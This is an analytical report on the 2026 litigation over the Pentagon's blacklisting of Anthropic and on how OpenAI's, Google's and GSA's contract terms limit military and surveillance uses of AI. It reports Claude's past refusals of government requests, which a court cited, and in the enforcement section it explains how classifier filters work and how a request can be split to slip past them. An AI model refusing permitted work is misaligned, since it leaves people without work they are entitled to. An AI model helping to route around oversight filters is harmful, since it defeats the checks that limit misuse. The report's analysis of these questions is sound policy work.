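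The department had skipped required steps as well. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

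Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order breached the separation of powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

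She granted a permanent injunction. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that the government was expected to appeal. Its earlier appeal, against the March injunction, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington were more receptive to the government from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought it mainly financial, and they did not want to manage the military's AI supply during the war with Iran. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the designation. At the hearing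 in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Its central holding, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, § 4713 covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that only § 3252, which refers to an "adversary" and to subversion, clearly required one.

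Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. The majority can reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But every AI company shapes its model's behaviour through training, so on the majority's reading every AI supplier manipulates its product. Only the defense secretary's view of the risk would then distinguish Anthropic from its competitors.

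The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. The National Law Review suggests that the government could designate an online software provider a supply chain risk because the provider can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become one by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

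The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system relying on Claude might therefore "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be partly right, because Anthropic cannot change a deployed model but decides how to train it before delivery, and training affects which requests the model refuses.

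This should worry the department less if its tests would catch such refusals, and in California it offered no evidence that they would miss them. The majority in Washington relied partly on Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had resolved those problems.

### Speech or refusal?

The two statutes are worded differently, which explains how one designation could be rejected in court while the other was allowed to stand. The courts also disagreed about free speech, but the wording does not account for this because both were considering the same events. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the criticism and the designation, because the department had removed Anthropic over a contract term it considered essential.

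The timing doesn't settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticized the department publicly and gave Anthropic's final refusal of the term. Two facts give the D.C. Circuit's view some support: Hegseth's threat two days earlier depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term, and the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. What officials wrote supports Lin's view. Hegseth's order attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

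The evidence for retaliation looks strongest for the measures that Lin blocked. A refusal to sign one department's contract might explain why that department would remove Claude from its systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

The courts disagreed about fair procedure too. Lin held that the government had to notify Anthropic and hear its reply before designating it. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit panel in Anthropic's case thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the need was urgent. By then Anthropic had responded, and the government had not changed its mind.

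### What a supplier can refuse and what a government can do about it

Both sides and both courts accept that a government can stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. A supplier can also refuse the government's terms, since neither ruling obliges Anthropic to provide Claude for any use. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but neither court had such an order to review, so the rulings leave open whether a government could force an AI company to drop its limits.

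The courts differ on what other consequences a supplier may face for refusing the government's terms. Lin's ruling bars the government from responding to a contract dispute with a government-wide ban and a boycott if its purpose is to punish criticism. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the defense secretary may treat the supplier as a security risk and keep its products out of other companies' defense work. Henderson described the contractor's choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

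The D.C. Circuit's ruling will probably matter more to the next supplier than Lin's decision, because Lin's decision does not bind other judges and the D.C. Circuit is the court that reviews designations under § 4713. A department that wants to exclude a supplier now has good reason to use that statute and to avoid insulting the supplier in its announcement.

The financial threat is large enough to affect a negotiation, even for a company that can survive it. Anthropic estimated that the measures in the California case would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller supplier with the same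 two objections could not count on such growth.

Neither court ruled on which uses of Claude are lawful. The parties had asked them to review how the government treated Anthropic after it refused the government's terms. Lin did not decide whether existing law would permit the surveillance that worried Anthropic, or when a weapon may act without a human decision. The issues reported from the D.C. Circuit were the meaning of "manipulate", whether milder measures were available, fair procedure and speech. The meaning of "any lawful use", the phrase that started the dispute, therefore remains as unsettled as it was in January.

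### The rehearing petition and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all of its judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response. The company also says that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process and ignores direct evidence of retaliation.

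The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). That claim is surprising, because the ruling worries companies far outside AI. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Full rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision improve Anthropic's chances. The § 4713 designation remains in force until the court decides otherwise.

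The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended at the start of September. It is unclear how much of the removal they have finished. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. In the California case, however, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The Washington Post reported on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notices, that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying a newer Anthropic model called Mythos.

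The restriction applies to contractors through a standard purchasing clause, changes to individual contracts, and requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The September ruling does not itself add a ban to any contract. The clause covers anything a company uses "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review expects enforcement to speed up, and says it is unclear whether the clause covers a contractor's accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude. Some companies may stop using Claude entirely because that is easier than working out which uses the clause covers.

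## The OpenAI and Google contracts: what the agreed words permit

On 27 February 2026, the day the government banned Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had nevertheless kept the two limits Anthropic had fought for, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had added a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The clauses it relies on appear in its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published on 28 February and extended on 2 March.

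Most of the contract remains secret. The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, so outsiders could not verify its claims. The government later released paperwork in a lawsuit but blacked out much of it. The published wording still shows roughly how far each limit extends.

### "All lawful purposes"

The main clause allows all lawful purposes, provided the use fits applicable law, the department's "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements and writes most of the protocols, so it largely controls two of the three conditions.

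An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of how much those protocols achieve. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets are only guidance in a memo, so a supplier can't rely on them as it could on contract terms.

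According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, explicit "all lawful use" wording is unusual in defence contracts. An army that buys trucks, for example, doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to drive them anywhere lawful. The wording matters for AI because it overrides the suppliers' usage policies.

### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI has publicly promised that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But its contract bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

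Because of the word "independently", the ban does not cover weapons whose targets a person approves, however quickly. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, warns about systems that keep a human in the loop in name only. He cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated and described their role as "a stamp of approval". Approval like this would probably satisfy the clause.

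The condition about human control excludes far more, because the ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. There may be no such rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. That leaves department policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

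The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The government calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and types of warfare, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer. When the department last revised the directive, the official presenting it told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does set requirements for the weapons it covers, including oversight by senior officials. But it requires human judgment, while OpenAI's clause refers to human control. A department lawyer could argue that a commander who decides to launch a swarm of drones has exercised judgment, that no policy requires anyone to control the swarm afterwards, and that OpenAI's ban therefore never applies.

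The department can also rewrite the directive. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not seem to have published a new version. Its position may already be changing. In April it approved a targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The department replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if a revised directive accepted monitoring as sufficient, OpenAI's weapons clause would permit it too, without a contract amendment.

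The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. The clause would prevent social credit scores, which OpenAI gives as an example of what the limit rules out, only if an existing rule required a person to approve each score.

The last sentence on weapons is firmer because it requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deployment, citing the directive "dtd 25 January 2023". A test report is a verifier that an inspector could ask to see. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no testing protocols specific to AI, so the department decides what counts as rigorous. A weapon that passes may be used for anything else the contract allows.

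### "Unconstrained monitoring" and data for sale

The original surveillance clause also has several qualifiers. When handling private information for "intelligence activities", the department must follow the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and a list of surveillance laws and orders. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities".

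"Unconstrained" is the weakest word in the clause because almost any official programme has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or a date for deleting the data. The department could therefore monitor millions of people and truthfully call the monitoring constrained. "Private" may not cover information that companies already sell. If an office classifies its work as base security rather than intelligence, the requirement to follow the listed authorities may not apply. A separate sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws already prohibit it.

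The listed authorities have allowed very large-scale surveillance. Laperruque points out that the government relied on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for about a decade. Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection abroad, was the basis for programmes that gathered data on millions of people. Broadly, agencies may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep those they pick up while pursuing foreign targets ("incidental collection"). Astral Codex Ten explains that an agency tapping an undersea cable for terrorist messages can end up with data on millions of Americans, and can later search it for a particular American.

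Buying personal data in bulk and analysing it with AI is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law" for the government, according to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). The law is least settled for location data. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never publicly explained how its purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment after that ruling, and no independent court has reviewed them.

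So when the department calls the analysis of bought location data "lawful", it relies on legal reasoning that outsiders can't read, and the people whose locations are in the data are unlikely to learn that they have grounds to sue.

### The March additions

OpenAI and the department added two sentences after widespread criticism of the original wording. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data.

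The new text is a real improvement. It omits the words "unconstrained" and "mass", so on its face it protects individual Americans as well as large groups. It explicitly mentions purchased data, whose absence was the largest gap in the first version. It also records the buyer's own interpretation of the ban on domestic surveillance, so the Defense Department could not easily claim that it had always understood the ban to allow deliberate tracking with bought data. India's nuclear suppliers never obtained such an interpretation of "peaceful purposes" from India.

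Because the ban uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it does not cover incidental collection. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of those users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans. It could reply that it was looking for people abroad and had not deliberately tracked any Americans.

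Laperruque also worries about the word "surveillance", because the government has long used it to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. That objection seems weaker here because the second sentence covers the "use" of commercially acquired information as well as its procurement, and "use" would add very little if the ban covered nothing after the purchase.

A similar argument helps OpenAI answer the objection that the new clause's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", limit it to forbidding surveillance that is already illegal. The government considers buying data legal, so if the clause banned only illegal surveillance, its sentence about purchased data would forbid nothing that the government regards as permitted, and the two sides would hardly have needed it "for the avoidance of doubt". A court would probably try to give that sentence some effect, although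 the drafters could have removed the problem by adding "whether or not lawful".

The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves another gap. In surveillance law it generally means citizens and permanent residents, so it omits foreign students and workers on temporary visas, even if they have lived in the country for years.

OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services under this agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that their use would require "a follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Because these agencies do much of the government's bulk surveillance and data buying, the exclusion probably limits these activities as much as any wording about intent. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the department to run its requests, and how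 the exclusion applies to task forces that combine the two. US Cyber Command, which has shared a commander with the NSA, had its own OpenAI contract, worth $3.5 million. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that this contract was active when the company announced the exclusion. The exclusion therefore depends on which office makes a request, whatever information it seeks, though the contract doesn't show that anyone evaded it.

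### Does the contract fix today's law?

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes to them cannot widen what the department may do. Its head of national security partnerships said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful on the date of signing.

The published text gives this claim little support. Only the 2023 weapons directive has a date that identifies a version, and that date is attached to the testing requirement. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. The main permission refers to "applicable law" and the weapons clause refers to "Department policy", both without a date. When only one reference is dated, a reader would normally conclude that the others include later changes to the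 law.

The national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted was also very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Jain said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing its policies. OpenAI's best reply is that an unpublished clause may fix the date of the law and policies that apply. That is possible, but OpenAI has had good reason to publish such a clause and hasn't done so. A supplier's private intention would not normally bind a buyer who signed a contract with different wording.

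Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the law would also preserve its gaps. The department could keep buying personal data as it does today, subject only to the March additions, and could use any autonomous weapon that the 2023 directive allows.

### Contracts that do freeze the law

Mining and oil investors have long used fixed references in their contracts, because a government that has attracted an oil company can later raise its taxes or cancel its rights. Lawyers call these provisions stabilisation clauses. In a well-known example, Libya's oil concessions provided that the parties would interpret each concession under the petroleum law and regulations in force on a particular date, and that later changes would not affect the company's rights without its consent. Libya nationalised the concessions anyway, and in 1977 the arbitrator in *Texaco v. Libya* ruled that the nationalisation had breached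 them.

Arbitrators have been stricter where the wording was general. In *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982), the contract barred Kuwait from annulling the concession by legislation, but the majority held that giving up the power to nationalise was so serious a promise that the contract would have to state it expressly. OpenAI's published terms are much vaguer than either contract. They don't fix the law as a whole at a particular date, require the supplier's consent to changes, or name an arbitrator.

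The purposes also differ, in that an oil company usually wants protection from stricter law that would limit its own conduct, while OpenAI wants protection from looser law that would let its customer do more. That makes OpenAI's request easier to justify in one respect, because limiting how a department uses one product doesn't stop legislators from regulating anything. Congress could still authorise a new kind of surveillance, and the department could carry it out with another supplier's software.

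The leading American case on promises of this kind is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). In the 1980s regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left many of the banks short of capital, and regulators seized some of them. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government owed the banks damages for breach of contract.

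The government had relied on two doctrines. Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court will read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. The leading opinion found that the banks did not have to meet this test, because they wanted compensation rather than to block the new law. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable as a contracting party for general laws it passes for the public. That defence also failed, because much of the 1989 law's effect was to release the government from its own promises.

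*Winstar* therefore allows for a fixed reference, but it helps OpenAI less than it helped the banks. The banks had lost money, while a supplier may earn more if the government uses its model more widely than agreed. Damages would not help the people under surveillance. A court might be reluctant to order the department to stop, and the unmistakability doctrine would probably matter again in that decision. *Winstar* may be irrelevant to the weapons clause. If that clause refers to whatever department policy requires at the time, the department can relax its policy without breaking a promise.

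### Google's reported terms

Google agreed in spring 2026 to supply its Gemini models for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". The public knows of the wording only through a report by The Information, based on one unnamed source. Reuters summarised the report in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it.

According to that report, the two sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally use "shall not" for a prohibition. "Should not" usually expresses advice or an expectation, so a department that ignored it could say it had broken no duty.

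The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. "Without appropriate human oversight and control" may describe only the weapons or the surveillance as well. If it covers both, the sentence allows mass surveillance of Americans under appropriate human oversight and control. "Appropriate" is the same flexible term used in Directive 3000.09.

Google's wording is better than OpenAI's on one point, autonomous weapons. It mentions "target selection" as part of such weapons, so it covers software that picks targets as well as software that steers a missile. It also doesn't depend on whether another rule requires human control.

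Two other terms undo most of this. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, so if the department decides that an operation is lawful, Google has little basis to object under the contract. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks. A company could reasonably accept that duty, because a filter designed for the public may block a military doctor's question about nerve agents. But the reported summary of the term doesn't limit the adjustments to fixing such mistakes.

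Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* adds that Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million competition to build drone swarms that respond to spoken commands. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. A supplier can enforce a refusal like this without inspecting anyone, because it just doesn't do the work. The refusal has less effect once the same customer has a general-purpose model on its own network and can use it for help with the swarm.

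### Location data on ten million residents

Suppose a department office that protects military bases buys a year of phone location records on ten million residents of three American cities. It asks a model to find the phones that often stop near a base, work out where their owners sleep, and rank them by risk. The office isn't an intelligence agency, its lawyers consider the purchase lawful, and the broker supplies device numbers instead of names.

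OpenAI's first wording would probably allow this. The office could say that it does security work, so the rules for intelligence activities don't apply. Even if they did apply, it could argue that the monitoring is constrained by its stated purpose and a 12-month limit on keeping the data. It could also say that records anyone can buy aren't private.

The amended wording would probably forbid it. The office chose data about American cities, so it would struggle to call the tracking of their residents unintentional. The wording's second sentence also expressly mentions commercially acquired information. The office might argue that a device number doesn't identify anyone, but it has asked the model for home addresses. The ban would still not protect residents who are neither US nationals nor permanent residents. If they make up one in 20, the clause leaves out 500,000 people.

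The case would be harder if the office bought a worldwide set of records to look for foreign agents, and the same ten million people were in it. The model would process the same movements, but the office could say that it collected them incidentally. If the office then ranked the Americans by risk, that should count as deliberate monitoring, but it is much less clear whether ranking everyone without checking who was American would count too.

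Surveillance of ten million people would surely count as "mass" under Google's reported wording. But the office could treat "should not" as guidance, or put an analyst in charge and call that appropriate oversight. If Google objected, the department would reply that the operation was lawful and that Google had no veto. Google might also have to adjust a filter that blocked the request.

Anthropic's proposed exclusion would forbid the analysis most clearly, because it ruled out mass domestic surveillance even where the law allowed it. The parties would have to define "mass" for smaller cases, but hardly for this one. A dispute over similar data may have ended the negotiations. Reporting quoted by thezvi in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* says the parties disagreed about analysing bulk data that could include Americans' movements, searches and card payments.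 But Anthropic couldn't see what officials typed into Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

### Enforcement through the software

OpenAI argues that its agreement is stronger than Anthropic's because it doesn't rely mainly on a usage policy. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. The department reaches the model through a cloud service, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside officials. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

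The argument has merit. Paragon needed Italy's permission to look at its logs, and Microsoft had only its own business records. A working filter can stop a request before anyone uses the answer, without a judge's ruling.

Cloud-only deployment also rules out putting the model inside a drone or missile. This limit is useful because a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link needs its software on board. OpenAI goes further and says that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten answers that a model in a data centre can steer a drone over a link, as a human pilot does.

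Choosing targets may need even less of a connection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system. If so, a cloud model could direct an autonomous weapon without running on the drone. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. A more basic problem, described in Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), is that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

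OpenAI plans to filter use with classifiers, programs that score requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier could detect a table of coordinates in Ohio, but it would have more trouble telling whether an analyst wanted them for an evacuation plan or a watch list, because the two requests may look alike. The base-protection office could also ask the model to write a program that groups phones by their overnight location, and then run that program elsewhere. The model would have contributed to the surveillance, but the classifier would have had only an ordinary programming request to score.

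A filter that stops only unlawful uses adds speed but no further limit. If it also stops lawful uses that cross OpenAI's limits, the department could complain that it isn't getting the "all lawful purposes" it was promised. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* cites a New York Times report that Altman accepted the department's wording but negotiated a right to build technical safeguards. OpenAI hasn't published a clause establishing whether that wording or the right to build safeguards prevails. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic adds to the risk, because the court treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a kind of manipulation.

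Refusals came up in OpenAI's negotiations. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. However, the request covered only final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate document shows that both sides signed some version of that amendment on 6 February. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right. Whether or not the clause was in the signed version, the department asked for a model that seldom refuses, and OpenAI's safeguards partly depend on refusals.

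### Secrecy, staff and termination

On a classified network, only people with clearances can see what the filters catch. A cleared engineer who notices a forbidden use may be unable to describe it to OpenAI's executives, as with Google's cleared staff under Israel's Nimbus contract. The Intercept reported that Amodei told Bloomberg News he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI's arrangement should give its staff a better view than Amodei had, but the public can't tell what they are allowed to report or to whom.

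According to The Intercept's records, the amended OpenAI contract of 27 February provides for company engineers to help officials install and use the system, including at combatant commands. The engineers may notice misuse, but the published description doesn't give them the job of inspecting for it. The same document has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers released on Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contain no such section. This is only weak evidence that their contracts lack one, because the government hasn't yet released the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

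OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the department breaks it, "as with any contract". It would first have to discover the breach and be able to prove it. It might also have to keep working in the meantime, since standard federal procurement contracts require suppliers to continue while a dispute is pending. OpenAI's deal is an agreement to develop prototypes, so different rules may apply, and the published clauses don't cover work during a dispute. If OpenAI ended the contract, the department could turn to another supplier on its list, so termination would do more to uphold the company's principles than to protect people under surveillance.

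The June memorandum makes both filters and termination harder to use. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that blocks a lawful request seems to prevent use, and a classifier update may count as a material change. A supplier could argue that a safeguard present from the start is part of the product the government approved. That argument is reasonable but doesn't cover filters added or changed later, and OpenAI says it will keep updating its classifiers.

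Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it targets companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. One objection from OpenAI would probably not lead to termination, but a company that regularly enforced its limits would risk it. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which again does not rule out lawful surveillance.

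### Later changes and other suppliers

On 17 March OpenAI agreed to sell its models to defence and other US agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, for classified and unclassified work, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*. This places Amazon between OpenAI and the agencies; Claude was also supplied through another company. OpenAI may still run its own filters on Amazon's cloud, but the announcement doesn't settle who can read the logs or switch off the service.

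On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and released almost nothing else about the terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had signed the same wording, whether OpenAI's agreement still used the February wording, and whether the agreements allowed incidental surveillance. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it had refused to Anthropic.

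OpenAI had asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company. If the department did so, the March additions may apply to several suppliers' products. If it didn't, an official who finds that OpenAI's contract forbids the location analysis could run it on another company's model. The department has also promised a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials. OpenAI expects the group to discuss privacy and new capabilities. It describes the group as a forum for dialogue and doesn't mention any power to decide whether a particular use breaks a contract.

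## Common rules for AI suppliers: purchasing clauses, bills and measurable limits

When AI companies negotiate separately, an agency that can't get a term from one supplier can try the next. A definition of permitted use that covered every supplier would stop this, whether it favoured the government or the suppliers. In 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, wrote a common clause for AI contracts. Congress could set common limits by statute, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how capable the models themselves may become.

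### A first draft that banned refusals

GSA published its first draft on 6 March, two days after Anthropic received notice that it was a supply chain risk. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". If a supplier's usage policy forbade sorting people by their political views but no law did, the supplier would have broken the contract by using a filter to block such a request.

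The draft did not require a supplier to retrain its model or change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A refusal learned in training was therefore probably safe, but the same refusal by a separate filter was not. The D.C. Circuit later came close to the opposite view when it held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks.

Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as turning the Defense Department's demand on Anthropic into a standard term for every AI supplier. The draft also covered AI that a contractor only used while doing government work, and made the contractor responsible for the companies behind that AI. In Mondaq's example, a 200-person firm selling a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to take responsibility for a model developer whose online terms it could not negotiate. Companies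 already on GSA's standing contracts would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their access.

### What replaced "any lawful"

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a much-changed draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins found in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the new draft dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. It was also limited to the model's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

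GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Law firms that compared it with the June draft do not report that either March provision returned. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that the agency can adopt before formal rulemaking. A class deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). GSA planned to start adding the clause to its large standing contracts on 6 November.

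The final clause also covers fewer contracts. It applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses AI only in its own back office.

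Because the clause limits the licence to the contract's purposes, an agency that buys a model to summarise benefit appeals has no licence under it to search the appeals for people who attend protests, even if the law would allow it. But each order sets its own purposes, and an agency can write them broadly. If an order gives its purpose as "all lawful agency functions", the licence is about as wide as it was in March. The June draft also removed a provision that had let the two sides revise parts of the clause for an individual order, so any adjustment needed written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase for the government.

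Suppliers can keep their usage policies under the final clause, but the clause prevails in a conflict. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists the documents that the clause overrides, including contractors' policies, terms of service and "click-wrap" agreements, which a user accepts by clicking a button. If an order includes a use that the supplier's policy bans, the supplier will probably lose a dispute over it. A supplier that wants to enforce a limit therefore needs to have it written into the order.

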